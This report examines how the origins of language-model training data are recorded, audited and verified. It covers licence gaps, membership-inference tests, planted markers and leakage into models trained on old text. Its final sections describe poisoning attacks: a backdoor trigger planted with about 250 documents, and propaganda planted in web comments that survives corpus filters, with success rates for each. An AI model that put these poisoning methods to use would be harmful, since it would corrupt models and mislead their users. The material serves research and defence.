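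The second audit, *Don't Trust the Label*, traced 232,270 chains, each leading from a dataset to a model trained on it and then to an application that uses the model. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared licence, so by default its creator keeps all rights. When the dataset had no licence, the model had one in 88.8% of cases, so someone who checked only the model's licence would usually miss the gap. For example, 1,656 applications use all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small language model with an Apache licence. Nine of the 21 datasets its makers say they trained it on have no declared licence, and three have share-alike licences.

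Licence restrictions tend to disappear between dataset and application. Permissive licences survived in 95.1% of cases, but share-alike licences survived in only 4.7%. A lost restriction is not necessarily a breach, because it is unsettled whether a model counts as an adaptation of its training data. The audit also covers only models whose makers declare their training datasets on Hugging Face. Only 7.1% do, and it is unknown whether the rest are better or worse. A tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model carried a licence although its dataset had none. The most heavily used of these datasets include ImageNet, The Pile and BookCorpus, so settling the licence status of a few well-known datasets would resolve a large share of these cases.

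Small error rates add up when a corpus has many sources. If a developer has 30 sources, and each independently has a hypothetical 99% chance of being entirely clean, the chance that all 30 are clean is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. With 68 sources, the number of datasets in Agaram's corpus, it would be about 50%. To be 99% sure that all 30 are clean, the developer would have to be about 99.97% sure of each. Real sources aren't independent, because many come from the same web crawls and share the same mistakes. But however the errors are related, a 99% chance for each source puts the chance for all 30 between 70% and 99%. A promise to use "only licensed data" covers every source, so it needs much better evidence than a claim about any one of them.

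### Inherited provenance

All these records depend on a document having an author who can be found. Synthetic text is written by a model, which was itself trained on other data. A full record would include the model's name and version, the prompt, any document the model was rewriting, and the provenance of the model's training data, though that provenance is almost never available.

The Common Pile excludes text generated by language models, but its YouTube transcripts come from Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model. Whisper is meant to write down what the speaker said, so it contributes far less to the text than a model that composes an answer. Still, a ban on "AI-generated text" needs to specify whether it covers transcription, translation and the reading of scanned pages.

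Agaram's developers had a rule of this kind and audited their own compliance with it. They allowed leading models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini to plan the work, write code and write the user's side of practice conversations. Only open-weight models, which anyone can download, were supposed to write the assistant's answers. In October 2026, Kumaresan and colleagues reported an audit of the post-training data behind a preview version of the model. The data contained 122 fixed questions and answers about the model's identity, and Claude had rewritten 37 lines of them, including some of the answers. The team had repeated the set eight times in training the preview, but left it out of the data for the released model.

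Much more text from leading models had entered during pretraining, because the team's rule about the data it generated did not cover public datasets. The team accepted any dataset published on Hugging Face under an open licence, regardless of how its publisher had produced it. One was a Tamil translation of Alpaca, with 51,699 examples whose original English answers came from an OpenAI model. Another was Tamil Orca, with 93,932 examples produced with GPT-4 and Gemini. Together they made up about 15% of the instruction data in the last stage of pretraining, and the released model was trained on all of it.

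Tamil Alpaca also had a laundered licence. Its page gives the licence as GPL-3.0, which allows commercial use, but the Alpaca data it translates are for non-commercial use only. For the scanned books, the team had turned page images into text with two AI tools whose terms restrict training on their output. The team asked both companies for permission but had not received it by the time of release. The affected text is under 1% of the tokens in either stage of pretraining.

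Following the rule fully would still have left a gap in the records, because most of the permitted answers came from Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model whose training corpus isn't public. A teacher model can also pass on traits that aren't visible in the text it writes, and a list of documents wouldn't record them. The audit still supports keeping records. The team could find these problems and count the examples involved because it had kept an inventory of every pretraining document and the history of its post-training data.

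A fine-tuned model's provenance also includes the data used to train its starting weights. Li started with Qwen3-4B-Base, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and first trained it to answer questions about medical abstracts. Li then fine-tuned it to read clinical trials using only the 1,431 permissively licensed reports, and released it under the Apache licence. Li discloses that nobody checked the licence of each abstract, and Alibaba has described the Qwen3 corpus only in general terms. Qwen3's Apache licence lets people reuse the weights but does not establish that Alibaba had permission to use the text behind them. "Permissively licensed" therefore accurately describes Li's model and the reports used in the last step, but may not describe everything the model was trained on.

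Adobe's image generator, Firefly, shows how the origins of training images can undermine a promise that a model is safe for business use. Adobe made that promise when it launched Firefly in 2023, because the model had trained on licensed pictures, mostly from its own library, Adobe Stock, and on works in the public domain. In April 2024 Bloomberg reported that about 5% of the training images were AI-generated, including some from Midjourney, a rival trained on pictures scraped from the web. The contributors who uploaded these images to Adobe Stock had licensed them to Adobe, but they could not grant rights on behalf of the artists whose work Midjourney had trained on. Adobe replied that it screens all stock images for trademarks, recognisable characters and artists' names, which reduces the risk of obvious copying but doesn't trace where an image's style or content came from. Adobe Stock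 requires contributors to label AI-generated images, so Adobe already had the information it needed to exclude them.

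## Can an outsider check what a model was trained on?

Unlike Adobe, an author or a regulator usually can't consult the developer's records and has to infer the training data from the finished model.

It is much easier to show that a developer used a text than to show that it didn't. If a chatbot recites three pages of an obscure novel, its developer almost certainly trained it on a copy. If the chatbot can't recite the novel, that is only weak evidence that the developer left it out, because models reproduce very little of their training text word for word. A promise such as "we used only licensed data" is even harder to confirm, because an outsider would have to rule out every unlicensed document that exists. Finding a single unlicensed book in the training data would disprove it.

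### Testing a single document

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given item was in a model's training data. Most versions for language models start from the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. Training reduces the loss on the training texts, so an unusually low loss on a text suggests that the model was trained on it. To calculate the loss, the tester needs the probability the model gave to each token. Anyone can get these probabilities from an open-weight model, but many commercial services don't reveal them.

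The method began with simpler models. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) tested classifiers built with commercial services from companies such as Google and Amazon. One of their datasets contained hospital discharge records, so knowing that someone's record was in the data would reveal that they had been a patient.

Language models are harder to test because they learn from far more text and often see each document only once. Some texts, such as a standard legal disclaimer, are also easy to predict whether or not the developer used them. The strongest tests allow for this by comparing the model with reference models trained in the same way without the document. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000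 reference models with up to a billion parameters. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a test scores a randomly chosen training document higher than a randomly chosen unused one, which is 0.5 for guessing. When the models saw each document once, as is common in large training runs, the AUC never reached 0.7.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran a cleaner experiment. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2) publishes the data and training order of its OLMo models, so the team could repeat the 50-billion-token midtraining of OLMo 2 1B and swap in documents of their choice. They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents and included one from each pair at random. For reference they used AI2's own run, which had the same data apart from the swaps and was a better reference than a real outsider would have.

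Training once on a document the model had never seen before made each of its tokens about 2% more probable on average, relative to the unused document it was paired with. The included document gained more in 85.4% of pairs, so the effect was clearly real. But the gains varied so much that a test calibrated to wrongly flag 1% of unused documents caught only 3.8% of the used ones. Tests without a reference model did little better than guessing, with a best AUC of 0.566.

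Some documents were much easier to detect than others. With a separate threshold for each kind of text, the test caught 52% of posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, but only 5.5% of scientific papers. Detection also rose with repetition, from about 6% of papers included once to 41% of those included four times and 79% of those included eight times. These figures are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each level. The effect faded with further training, and documents from the first sixth of the run kept at most about a fifth of their peak effect. Post-training left 89% of the average effect in place, so turning a model into an assistant does little to hide what it was trained on.

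### What a positive or negative result is worth

Suppose a test flags 20% of the books a developer trained on and 1% of those it didn't. An authors' society runs it on 10,000 books, 500 of which the developer used. The test flags 100 of those 500 and 95 of the other 9,500, so a flagged book has about a 51% chance (100 in 195) of being one the developer used. That could justify asking the developer about the book, but not accusing it of having used it.

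The test is negative for the remaining 9,805 books, 400 of which the developer used. A negative result lowers the probability that a book was used only from 5% to about 4%. A positive result multiplies the odds by 0.20/0.01, or 20, while a negative one multiplies them by 0.80/0.99, or about 0.8. For a negative result to lower the probability to 0.1% with the same false-positive rate, the test would have to detect about 98% of the books used.

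A positive result is also more reliable when a larger share of the candidate documents were in the training data. At the 3.8% detection rate that Banaei and colleagues measured, a flagged document has a 17% chance of having been in the training data if 5% of the candidates were, but less than a 1% chance if only 0.2% were. An author with a particular reason to suspect a developer therefore learns more from a positive result than someone who tests a whole library.

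### The missing control group

These calculations assume that the tester knows the false-positive rate, which is the probability that the test would flag this document if the developer had left it out of the training data. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data* that nobody can know this rate for a large commercial model. To measure it, the tester would have to train the same model repeatedly without the document. Outsiders have neither the data nor the training procedure, and training a large model even once costs too much.

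Testers have looked for substitutes for the missing models. The most common is a set of articles published after the developer finished collecting data, which the model can't have seen. But new articles mention new events and people, and may be harder for the model to predict for that reason alone. In experiments by Debeshee Das and colleagues, simple classifiers that didn't use the model did better on such data than the best published membership tests, so those tests may have been detecting publication dates.

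Another substitute is an author's unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random, so the books might equally well have been about "Leo Osborne". If a developer removed every excerpt of the Harry Potter books from its corpus, its model would still assign a higher probability to the published text than to the Leo Osborne version, because it would have learned about Harry Potter from Wikipedia, reviews and fan sites. The test would then wrongly indicate that the model was trained on the books.

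A public training recipe can make a good reference model possible. Banaei and colleagues tried a second AI2 run, which used the same data in a different random order, and it gave 92% of the advantage of the exact reference. But that run required the same data mixture, and an outsider who has the full mixture can usually search it for the document instead of using the test.

Many documents also have near-copies, a problem that even unlimited retraining would not remove. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 200 news stories that also existed in slightly different versions, for instance because several sites had carried the same agency report. They fine-tuned 128 copies of Pythia-2.8B, an open model, on different selections, and set a test to wrongly flag 1% of unused stories as training data. When the training data included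 another version of a story, the test flagged 99.7% of the unused originals. Removing the closest copies and retraining hardly helped.

The test did reliably detect that the model had trained on some version of the story. That may be enough for a journalist who wants to know whether her reporting went into the model, but it won't settle a dispute with a developer who claims to have licensed the story from another newspaper. It also won't show whether a developer kept a promise to exclude one website if the promise doesn't cover the sites that copy from it.

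A developer who wants to avoid detection can reword texts before training. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, found that membership tests became much weaker when they fine-tuned models on paraphrases of the texts. They conclude that such tests can't serve as evidence on their own. They also note that the court in the Anthropic books case relied on documents and the company's admissions, with no technical analysis of the model.

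### Testing a whole collection

A newspaper or an archive can test many documents together, and the small effects add up. With 13 matched pairs, Banaei and colleagues could detect about 80% of the time that a developer had used a collection, at a 5% false-positive rate. They needed 14 pairs when the reference was the second AI2 run, and 87 when it was the published checkpoint from just before midtraining.

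This works only if the unused documents are of the same kind as the suspected ones. Training on some scientific papers made the model better at predicting other, unseen papers. This general improvement was about 4% per token, compared with about 2% from including a particular paper. In more than 99.9% of trials comparing 13 unused papers with unused StackExchange posts, the test falsely indicated that the developer had trained on the papers. Adding more papers would not correct this error, because they all share the same bias. An archive could prepare for a future test by permanently withholding a random sample of documents from publication, but it would still have to account for the effects of publication that Zhang and colleagues describe.

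*Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (Huang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only a chatbot's ordinary answers and does not test individual documents. It prompts the model with neutral text, turns the answers into further prompts, and builds a sample of what the model tends to write. It then compares the sample with the owner's dataset, looking for similar meanings expressed in similar vocabulary. In tests on medical and legal data, the method detected 95.62% of the cases in which a dataset had been used, with a false alarm rate of 4.38%. It still worked when the developer had paraphrased the data or passed it through a teacher model.

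However, the fingerprint identifies a style of data, not particular records. In one test, the method gave a positive result even though the owner's sample contained none of the records used in training, because both sets came from the same medical website. A developer who had lawfully obtained similar conversations from that site could wrongly appear to have used the owner's data. The team also chose its threshold partly using the datasets it tested, so the error rates could be higher on other datasets. When the similarity is too low, the method correctly reports "insufficient evidence" of use, since a low score doesn't show that the developer left the data out.

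### Markers planted in advance

A data owner can create a valid control group by acting before publication. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a random string, known as a canary, to a document. Suppose a newspaper picks one string at random from 1,000 equally likely ones and hides it in the code of its web pages. It later ranks all 1,000 by the probability the model assigns to them. If the developer never collected the pages, the hidden string has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. More generally, if the owner picks from *K* strings and counts any of the top *k* places as a positive result, the false-positive rate is at most *k*/*K*. The owner doesn't have to know anything about the developer's data. The string must be meaningless, so that nobody writes about it elsewhere.

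In *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026) make these marks invisible by inserting characters that computers store but don't display. Each mark has two parts, a cue and a reply. The tester gives the model a passage containing the cue and checks whether it produces the reply, then repeats this with unused marks for comparison. The method detected 96.7% of cases of use with no false positives, and it required the developer to have used only about 40 marked documents. The marks also remained after six standard procedures for cleaning training data.

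This approach has important limits. The team tested it in fine-tuning, where the marked documents made up a much larger share of the data than they would in pretraining. Owners can't mark text that is already in circulation. The team also assumed that the developer wouldn't try to remove the marks, but a developer who knew about them could write a short program to delete invisible characters.

Markers could still help enforce an exclusion commitment. The Irish regulator, for instance, could open test mailboxes, fill them with marked messages, connect them to a company's AI agent and test the next model for the marks. Finding them would be strong evidence that the company broke its commitment, but not finding them would mean little, since the company might have trained on the messages without the model memorising the marks, or trained only on rewritten versions.

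Zhang and colleagues also accept word-for-word reproduction as proof of use. If a model reproduces a long, unusual passage exactly from a short prompt, coincidence is very unlikely because so many other continuations were possible. The owner doesn't have to prepare anything in advance, but the method works only for text the model has memorised and doesn't identify which copy the developer used.

### Tracing an answer to its source

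When a developer publishes its corpus, anyone can look for the origins of a particular answer. AI2's OLMoTrace, released in 2025, takes an answer from an OLMo model and finds long passages in it that appear word for word in the training data. A prebuilt index lets it search trillions of tokens in a few seconds. A match shows that the text was in the published corpus, but not that the matching document caused the answer, because the model may have learned the same phrase from many places. The search also misses sources that the model has paraphrased.

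Finding paraphrased sources is much harder. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) created 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that don't exist, so that each fact had a known source. They trained nine models on the articles and asked the models questions about them. Their best method placed a correct source among its top ten suggestions 52.2% of the time, compared with 37.3% for the best ordinary search method. Even with the whole corpus available, an auditor using this method would often check ten documents without finding a correct source.

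Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, instead train a model to name the dataset behind each answer when a developer adds a special code to the prompt. The labels were right more than 95% of the time across five datasets. But a small separate classifier given only the answers did slightly better, at about 98%, so the labels may reflect recognisable subject matter as much as origin. The method also depends on the developer to label the datasets, so a model trained on a secret, unlabelled collection of novels would have no label to report for it.

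Tracing can expose an error in a published corpus, but it can't show that the corpus is complete, which requires evidence about the training run.

### Checking the training run itself

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that developers give a verifier a transcript of the training run, containing the data in order, the code, and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at intervals). The developer commits to its random seed beforehand so that it can't choose a convenient one later. The verifier can then repeat the training from one checkpoint to the next and see whether the weights match. Another check needs less computation. Models temporarily do best on the data they have just trained on, so if a checkpoint shows no such improvement on the data declared for that stage, the developer probably didn't use it.

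Passing the low-compute check is good evidence that the developer used the declared data. Repeating part of the run can also expose undeclared data, but only in the parts repeated. Suppose checkpoints divide the run into 1,000 segments and the verifier repeats 50 at random, using about 5% of the original computation. The verifier would have a 96% chance of catching a developer who added secret data in 60 segments, but only a 5% chance if the data was added in a single segment. The effects of very small additions might also be hard to distinguish from the slight differences that arise when the same program runs on different chips. The verifier must also see the data and weights, which most companies would allow only under strict conditions.

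A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to prove that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs. A developer could publish hashes of its dataset, starting weights and final weights, then prove that the stated training program produces the final weights from the other two. This would establish that the training run used the declared data and nothing else. It would not reveal what the dataset contains, so someone would still have to inspect the data and the history of any starting weights.

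Proofs of training take far too long to generate for large models. Abbaszadeh and colleagues reported in 2024 that their Kaizen system took 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image classifier with 10 million parameters. The midtraining of OLMo 2 1B has 23,852 steps, and the model has about a hundred times as many parameters. Even at 15 minutes a step, the proof would take 248 days, and the actual time would be much longer because each step involves more computation. Huang and colleagues also point out that the owner of stolen data can't force an uncooperative developer to produce a proof.

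Attestation by secure hardware achieves a similar result with fewer resources. A secure chip computes a hash of the software running on it and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. If the software records the hash of every file it loads and has no other way to take in data, the signed record shows exactly which files went into the run. This is better evidence than a record the developer signs itself, but an outsider must still trust the chip maker and whoever checked the software for hidden ways to load data.

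Training usually runs on many chips that constantly exchange data, and secure chips have to encrypt these exchanges. In 2025, Lee and colleagues studied training on four of Nvidia's secure processors and found that each step took eight times as long on average, and more than 40 times as long in the worst case. Nvidia's newer chips encrypt the links in hardware, which should remove most of this delay, but it is unclear how well that works across the tens of thousands of chips in a large run.

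All three methods have to cover every stage of training, including post-training, and someone must check that the verified model is the one deployed. That check is simple when the weights are public, because anyone can compute their hash and compare it with the verified model's. A customer who uses a model through a website can't do this and needs other proof of which model is answering.

### Certification by review

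None of these methods can establish that a licence is genuine, so somebody has to read the contracts. Fairly Trained, a nonprofit that Ed Newton-Rex founded after leaving Stability AI, certifies generative models whose developers have the rights to any copyrighted work they train on. He described the process in early 2024 in Scientific American's *This Computer Scientist Seeks a Future Where AI Development Values Copyright*. A company answers written questions about its training data, its licences and how it makes sure that employees use only approved sources. The certificate lasts a year. Fairly Trained does not inspect the company's systems, and Newton-Rex called the process largely "trust-based".

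He defended this by saying that companies which train without licences are "pretty open about it". That was a reasonable argument for a new scheme with little commercial value. But if customers start to insist on the certificate, companies will have more reason to give misleading answers. Honest companies can also be wrong about their own data, as the Agaram team found when it audited its corpus.

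The first nine companies that Fairly Trained certified made models for music, audio or images. At the time, Newton-Rex knew of no large language model that could qualify. But in March 2024 Fairly Trained certified one, KL3M, which 273 Ventures had trained mainly on legal, financial and government documents.

A stricter review could add random checks. If an auditor picks 300 documents at random from the corpus and finds a valid licence for every one, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the documents are unlicensed. In a corpus of a billion documents, that could still leave nearly ten million unlicensed. The auditor can also only sample from the corpus the company provides, so the company would need an attested training run to show that it left nothing out.

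## How does excluded or tampered material get into a restricted dataset?

A developer can hand over its whole corpus in good faith and still be wrong about what is in it. Such mistakes are usually hard to spot, since an unlicensed article reads much like a licensed one. They are easier to spot in "vintage" models, which are trained only on old text. If a model's training text is supposed to have a cutoff at the end of 1930 and the model can describe the United Nations, newer material must have got in. Researchers build vintage models to study, for example, whether a model could foresee events or reinvent machines that came after its cutoff. Later text would spoil these experiments, so researchers look hard for it, and several teams have described what they found.

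### Leaks in a model of 1930

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model that they released in April 2026. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff for the training text because works published by then are in the public domain in the United States.

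Modern text can enter a corpus restricted to old text when a document has the wrong date, or when a later editor has added material such as an introduction or footnotes to an old book. To catch it, the team built an anachronism classifier, which uses the short runs of words in each document to judge whether the document is too modern. Because the classifier judges whole documents, it could easily miss a two-page introduction from the 1950s in a 400-page Victorian novel.

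Some later material still got into the dataset. The team published an answer in which talkie names Franklin D. Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, as president in 1936. The answer also lists New Deal laws, two of them with the wrong year. (In the announcement, the team attributes this answer to an earlier 7-billion-parameter version in one place and to the released model in another.) The released model can also give some correct details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

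Transcription can also introduce excluded material. All the text came from paper, so software had to convert images of the pages into text. Modern transcription tools use language models and make far fewer errors than older software, but Levine and colleagues found that they tend to insert modern facts. If a tool adds a sentence to the text of a book from 1890, a provenance record would not reveal it, because the book's recorded date is still correct. Using older software reduces performance. For the same amount of computation, a model trained on its output reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions, or 70% after some simple cleaning. The team is now developing its own transcription system for old print.

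Modern influence also entered during post-training, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged talkie's answers. Sonnet's average score for how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5 during training. The team then trained talkie on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6. After training with an AI judge, the 7-billion-parameter version answered in lists, like a web article. Levine and colleagues acknowledge the problem and hope to use vintage models as judges in future.

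In the same announcement, the team calls vintage models "contamination-free by construction", meaning that the models have not already seen the questions in a benchmark test. This is close to right for the team's test of whether talkie can learn to write Python, a programming language from the 1990s, since a few leaked pages about the United Nations would not help with that. The claim is much less safe for forecasting. The team measured how badly the model predicts short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events, and found that its predictions get worse after 1930, especially for the 1950s and 1960s. Leaked text about the 1930s and 1940s could partly explain why the predictions don't worsen most until the 1950s.

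### Journals dated by their first volume

TypewriterLM, released in June 2026, has a cutoff of 1913 and a corpus of 54 billion tokens. Luo and colleagues cleaned the corpus with rules that removed material libraries and editors add to old books, including ownership stamps, catalogue numbers, donors' notes, web addresses, publishers' addresses and editors' credits. From the Harvard collection, they kept only books that scored above 92 for transcription quality. These rules don't help when the whole volume is modern.

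Some volumes from after the 1913 cutoff got through because Luo and colleagues filtered the Harvard collection by each item's main catalogue date. This is the year of printing for a single book, but it may be the year of the first volume for a journal or series. Any later volume of a series that began before 1913 could therefore pass. TypewriterLM's output included the fact that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, which the team traced to *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that started in 1882. An earlier version of the model produced a description of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and the likely source is the journal of the US House of Representatives, which goes back to 1789. Both matches are only probable. For instance, the model's output dated the Czechoslovak republic to 27 November, while the mineral report gives 18 October. The team has not found the source of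 another leak, about the founding of the International Labour Organization in 1919.

A copyright check would not have caught either volume, because US government publications are in the public domain however recent they are. A corpus can therefore consist entirely of public-domain text and still include material published after its cutoff date.

TypewriterLM's post-training was stricter than talkie's, since nearly every word of an answer had to come from its old source passage. To get beyond the first thousand examples, the team trained TypewriterLM to write a question for each old answer. A language model then judged the results, and the team kept 287,860 question-answer pairs. Each decision to keep or discard a pair carries at most one bit, so this step can leak much less information than conversations with Claude can. But the judge made at least 287,860 of these decisions, presumably by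 a modern standard of what makes a good answer.

### Why a recall test understates leakage

To measure leakage, Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the 18th to 21st centuries. They first measured how well models predict a description of each event. Before post-training, TypewriterLM averaged 1.24 bits per byte for events before its cutoff and 1.60 for later ones, where a higher number means worse prediction. This suggests that the corpus contains little about later events, but it could easily include a few modern volumes without noticeably changing the average.

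They then asked each model about an event and when it happened. They excluded events whose description gave a year and events that Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, a current Google model, could not answer correctly, which left 1,744 events. Gemini also marked the answers. The strict standard required the right year and a correct fact that was not in the question. The relaxed standard required only the fact.

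By the strict standard, the version of TypewriterLM with the larger set of examples recalled one of 1,168 events after its cutoff, and talkie recalled none of 1,025. By the relaxed standard, TypewriterLM recalled about seven and talkie about nine. Talkie's strict score of zero is a reason to be wary of the test, because talkie's developers had already found that it contains information about the war. In an earlier run, talkie had also given the right year for the start of the New Deal.

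A recall test can detect leaked text only if the model has memorized it, and these models memorize little. TimeCapsuleLLM, a small model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, recalled no later events at all. But by the strict standard it also recalled no events from before its cutoff, so it might have scored about the same even if its corpus had included some modern books.

A rough correction is possible. If leaked text covers a share *c* of later events, and the model recalls a covered event with probability *r*, the test score will be about *c* × *r*. The model's recall of events before its cutoff gives an estimate of *r*, and dividing the test score by that estimate gives an estimate of *c*. The table applies this correction to the relaxed scores.

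| Model | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled | Estimated share of later events covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 0.5% | 0.0% | too little recall to estimate |
| TypewriterLM before post-training | 6.1% | 0.4% | 7% |
| TypewriterLM after post-training | 20.3% | 0.6% | 3% |
| talkie before post-training | 8.8% | 0.3% | 3% |
| talkie after post-training | 53.3% | 0.9% | 2% |

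For TypewriterLM after post-training, the estimate is five times the reported rate. The estimates are all imprecise because each rests on nine events or fewer, and the two TypewriterLM rows differ by a factor of two even though the pretraining data were the same. The true shares may well be higher, because models memorize repeated facts better, and a leaked fact may appear in a single volume, while thousands of old books mention the Battle of Waterloo.

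The table also suggests that post-training did not give talkie many of the later facts. Talkie recalled three times as many later events after post-training, but it also recalled six times as many earlier ones, as one would expect if it had simply become better at answering questions. The benchmark doesn't test whether a model has picked up modern manners or values. Luo and colleagues note that leaked social values would be hard to detect, because someone would have to draw out particular answers and judge them.

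Correct guesses can make leakage look worse than it is. A model told that a new republic has been founded may guess correctly that it held elections. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, measured this effect by giving models a date and asking whether the US economy had grown by more than 2% a year in that quarter. A model whose training data ended in 2011 scored an AUC of 0.60 on quarters from 2012 to 2024, where random guessing would give 0.5. It could not have known the answers, but general expectations about dates and periods helped it beat chance. A fair test for leakage therefore compares a model's score with that of a model that cannot know the answers. When the training corpus is open, searching it is better still. Arunkumar and colleagues searched OLMo 2's corpus and found that its documents from the US Federal Reserve stop in November 2022,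 a year before the cutoff its developers had stated.

### Auditing the text before training

Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, audited a corpus of 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918 before training on it. The audit searched for words and phrases that should not appear, such as "Hitler", "Gestapo" and "digitized by". "Stalin" was unsuitable because it appears as a surname in the press of 1914. Weaker signs, such as web addresses, counted only if the document also used newer spelling. Dates after 1918 were also unreliable signs, because a loan issued in 1908 ran until 1968 and a scanning error had turned 1289 into 1989 in an old encyclopedia.

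Kocur excluded 3,733 documents, or 2.47% of the text, including 418 duplicates. Before the audit, 331 documents contained "Hitler" and afterwards none did, but this is no evidence that the corpus is clean, because the filter removes every document with the word. Modern books that avoid the listed words would pass, so Kocur also checked where nearly 4,000 scans had come from. Thirteen were modern editions from the Internet Archive's lending library, and the date field had flagged none of them. An earlier cleaning step had probably destroyed some evidence too, because it deleted lines with too few alphabetic words, and with them 47% of the four-digit numbers between 1919 and 2029.

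After training the models, Kocur found another dating error. Wolne Lektury, a Polish online library of transcribed literature, files each work under a literary period, so a later translation of an old novel gets the novel's period. Ninety later texts had entered the corpus this way, including 11 volumes of Proust in a translation from the late 1930s. They make up 0.04% of the corpus. Counting every work whose author or translator lived past 1918 raises the figure to 0.38%. Kocur asks readers to take "trained on pre-1918 text" as shorthand for a corpus limited by catalogue dates, checked by audit, and known to contain these exceptions.

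Kocur also tested the largest model on 14 modern words that the filter had never used, including "penicillin" and "radar". The model needed 4.00 bits per byte for them, compared with 0.89 for words of the period. It scored almost the same, 3.95, on the filter's own words, so it lacks modern vocabulary generally, not only the filtered words. When Kocur prompted it about the fall of the Berlin Wall, it gave the year as 1896 and described a collapsing building that killed a crown prince.

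The corpus still contains 27 uploads from members of the public that passed every content check but have no rights statement. There is no sign that anyone tampered with them, but they got in because the list of permitted sources included a repository that anyone can add to. Someone could deliberately add tampered material the same way.

### Planting material in a trusted source

Poisoning is the deliberate planting of data meant to change how a model trained on it behaves. Restricting a dataset to approved sources gives limited protection, because other people may be able to edit those sources. Wikipedia's volunteers, for example, remove most bad edits, but a developer trains on a copy made at one moment, which keeps any bad edits not yet removed. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. Printed books are safer, since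 nobody can edit an 1880 printing, although someone could still alter the transcription or the catalogue entry.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The team tested whether an attacker must control some percentage of the training data to poison a model, as researchers had assumed, which would be impractical for the largest corpora. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more clean text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into each corpus to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. The model was supposed to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

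With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, which had as many parameters and training tokens as talkie, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens. The number of planted documents mattered far more than their share of the data. (Damage to a model's general quality is different, and Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that it does grow with the poisoned share.)

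So a developer can't rely on a large corpus to dilute a backdoor. Spot checks won't help much either. If an auditor reads 300 random documents from a corpus of a billion, the chance that the sample will include any of 250 planted documents is about 1 in 13,000.

The main experiment tested one narrow behaviour, gibberish output, which the team chose because it is easy to measure during pretraining. Anthropic says the finding concerns "simple backdoors" and "low-stakes behaviors". In smaller experiments, the number of planted examples also mattered more than their share for triggers that made a model switch from English to German or made a fine-tuned model comply with harmful requests. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive realistic post-training, and they called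 earlier evidence on this inconclusive.

### Later experiments on poisoning

Planted text also has to get past the developer's filters. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often text planted in readers' comments on web pages would do so. They simulated the process on stored pages and posted nothing on live sites. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages concerned then passed the filters used for Dolma 3, a well-known open corpus. Multiplying these figures gives 0.13% of all pages. This is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, so a developer who vets Wikipedia carefully but ignores comments leaves the larger of the two routes unchecked.

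The team then trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When this text made up 0.1% of the training tokens, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of comparisons, up from 52.5% without the planted text. Post-training on clean examples removed most of the effect, leaving an increase of 2.6 percentage points. Smaller models kept more of the effect. All of these models were tiny by current standards, so it is unclear whether the trend continues at larger sizes.

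Graf and colleagues suggest that developers separate comments from the main text of a page and treat pages where anyone can post as riskier. Both steps require knowing where each part of a document came from, which an ordinary record of web addresses and licences doesn't include. Graf and colleagues also tested having a model rewrite web text before training. Rewriting removed planted gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims, presumably because a faithful rewrite keeps what a text asserts.

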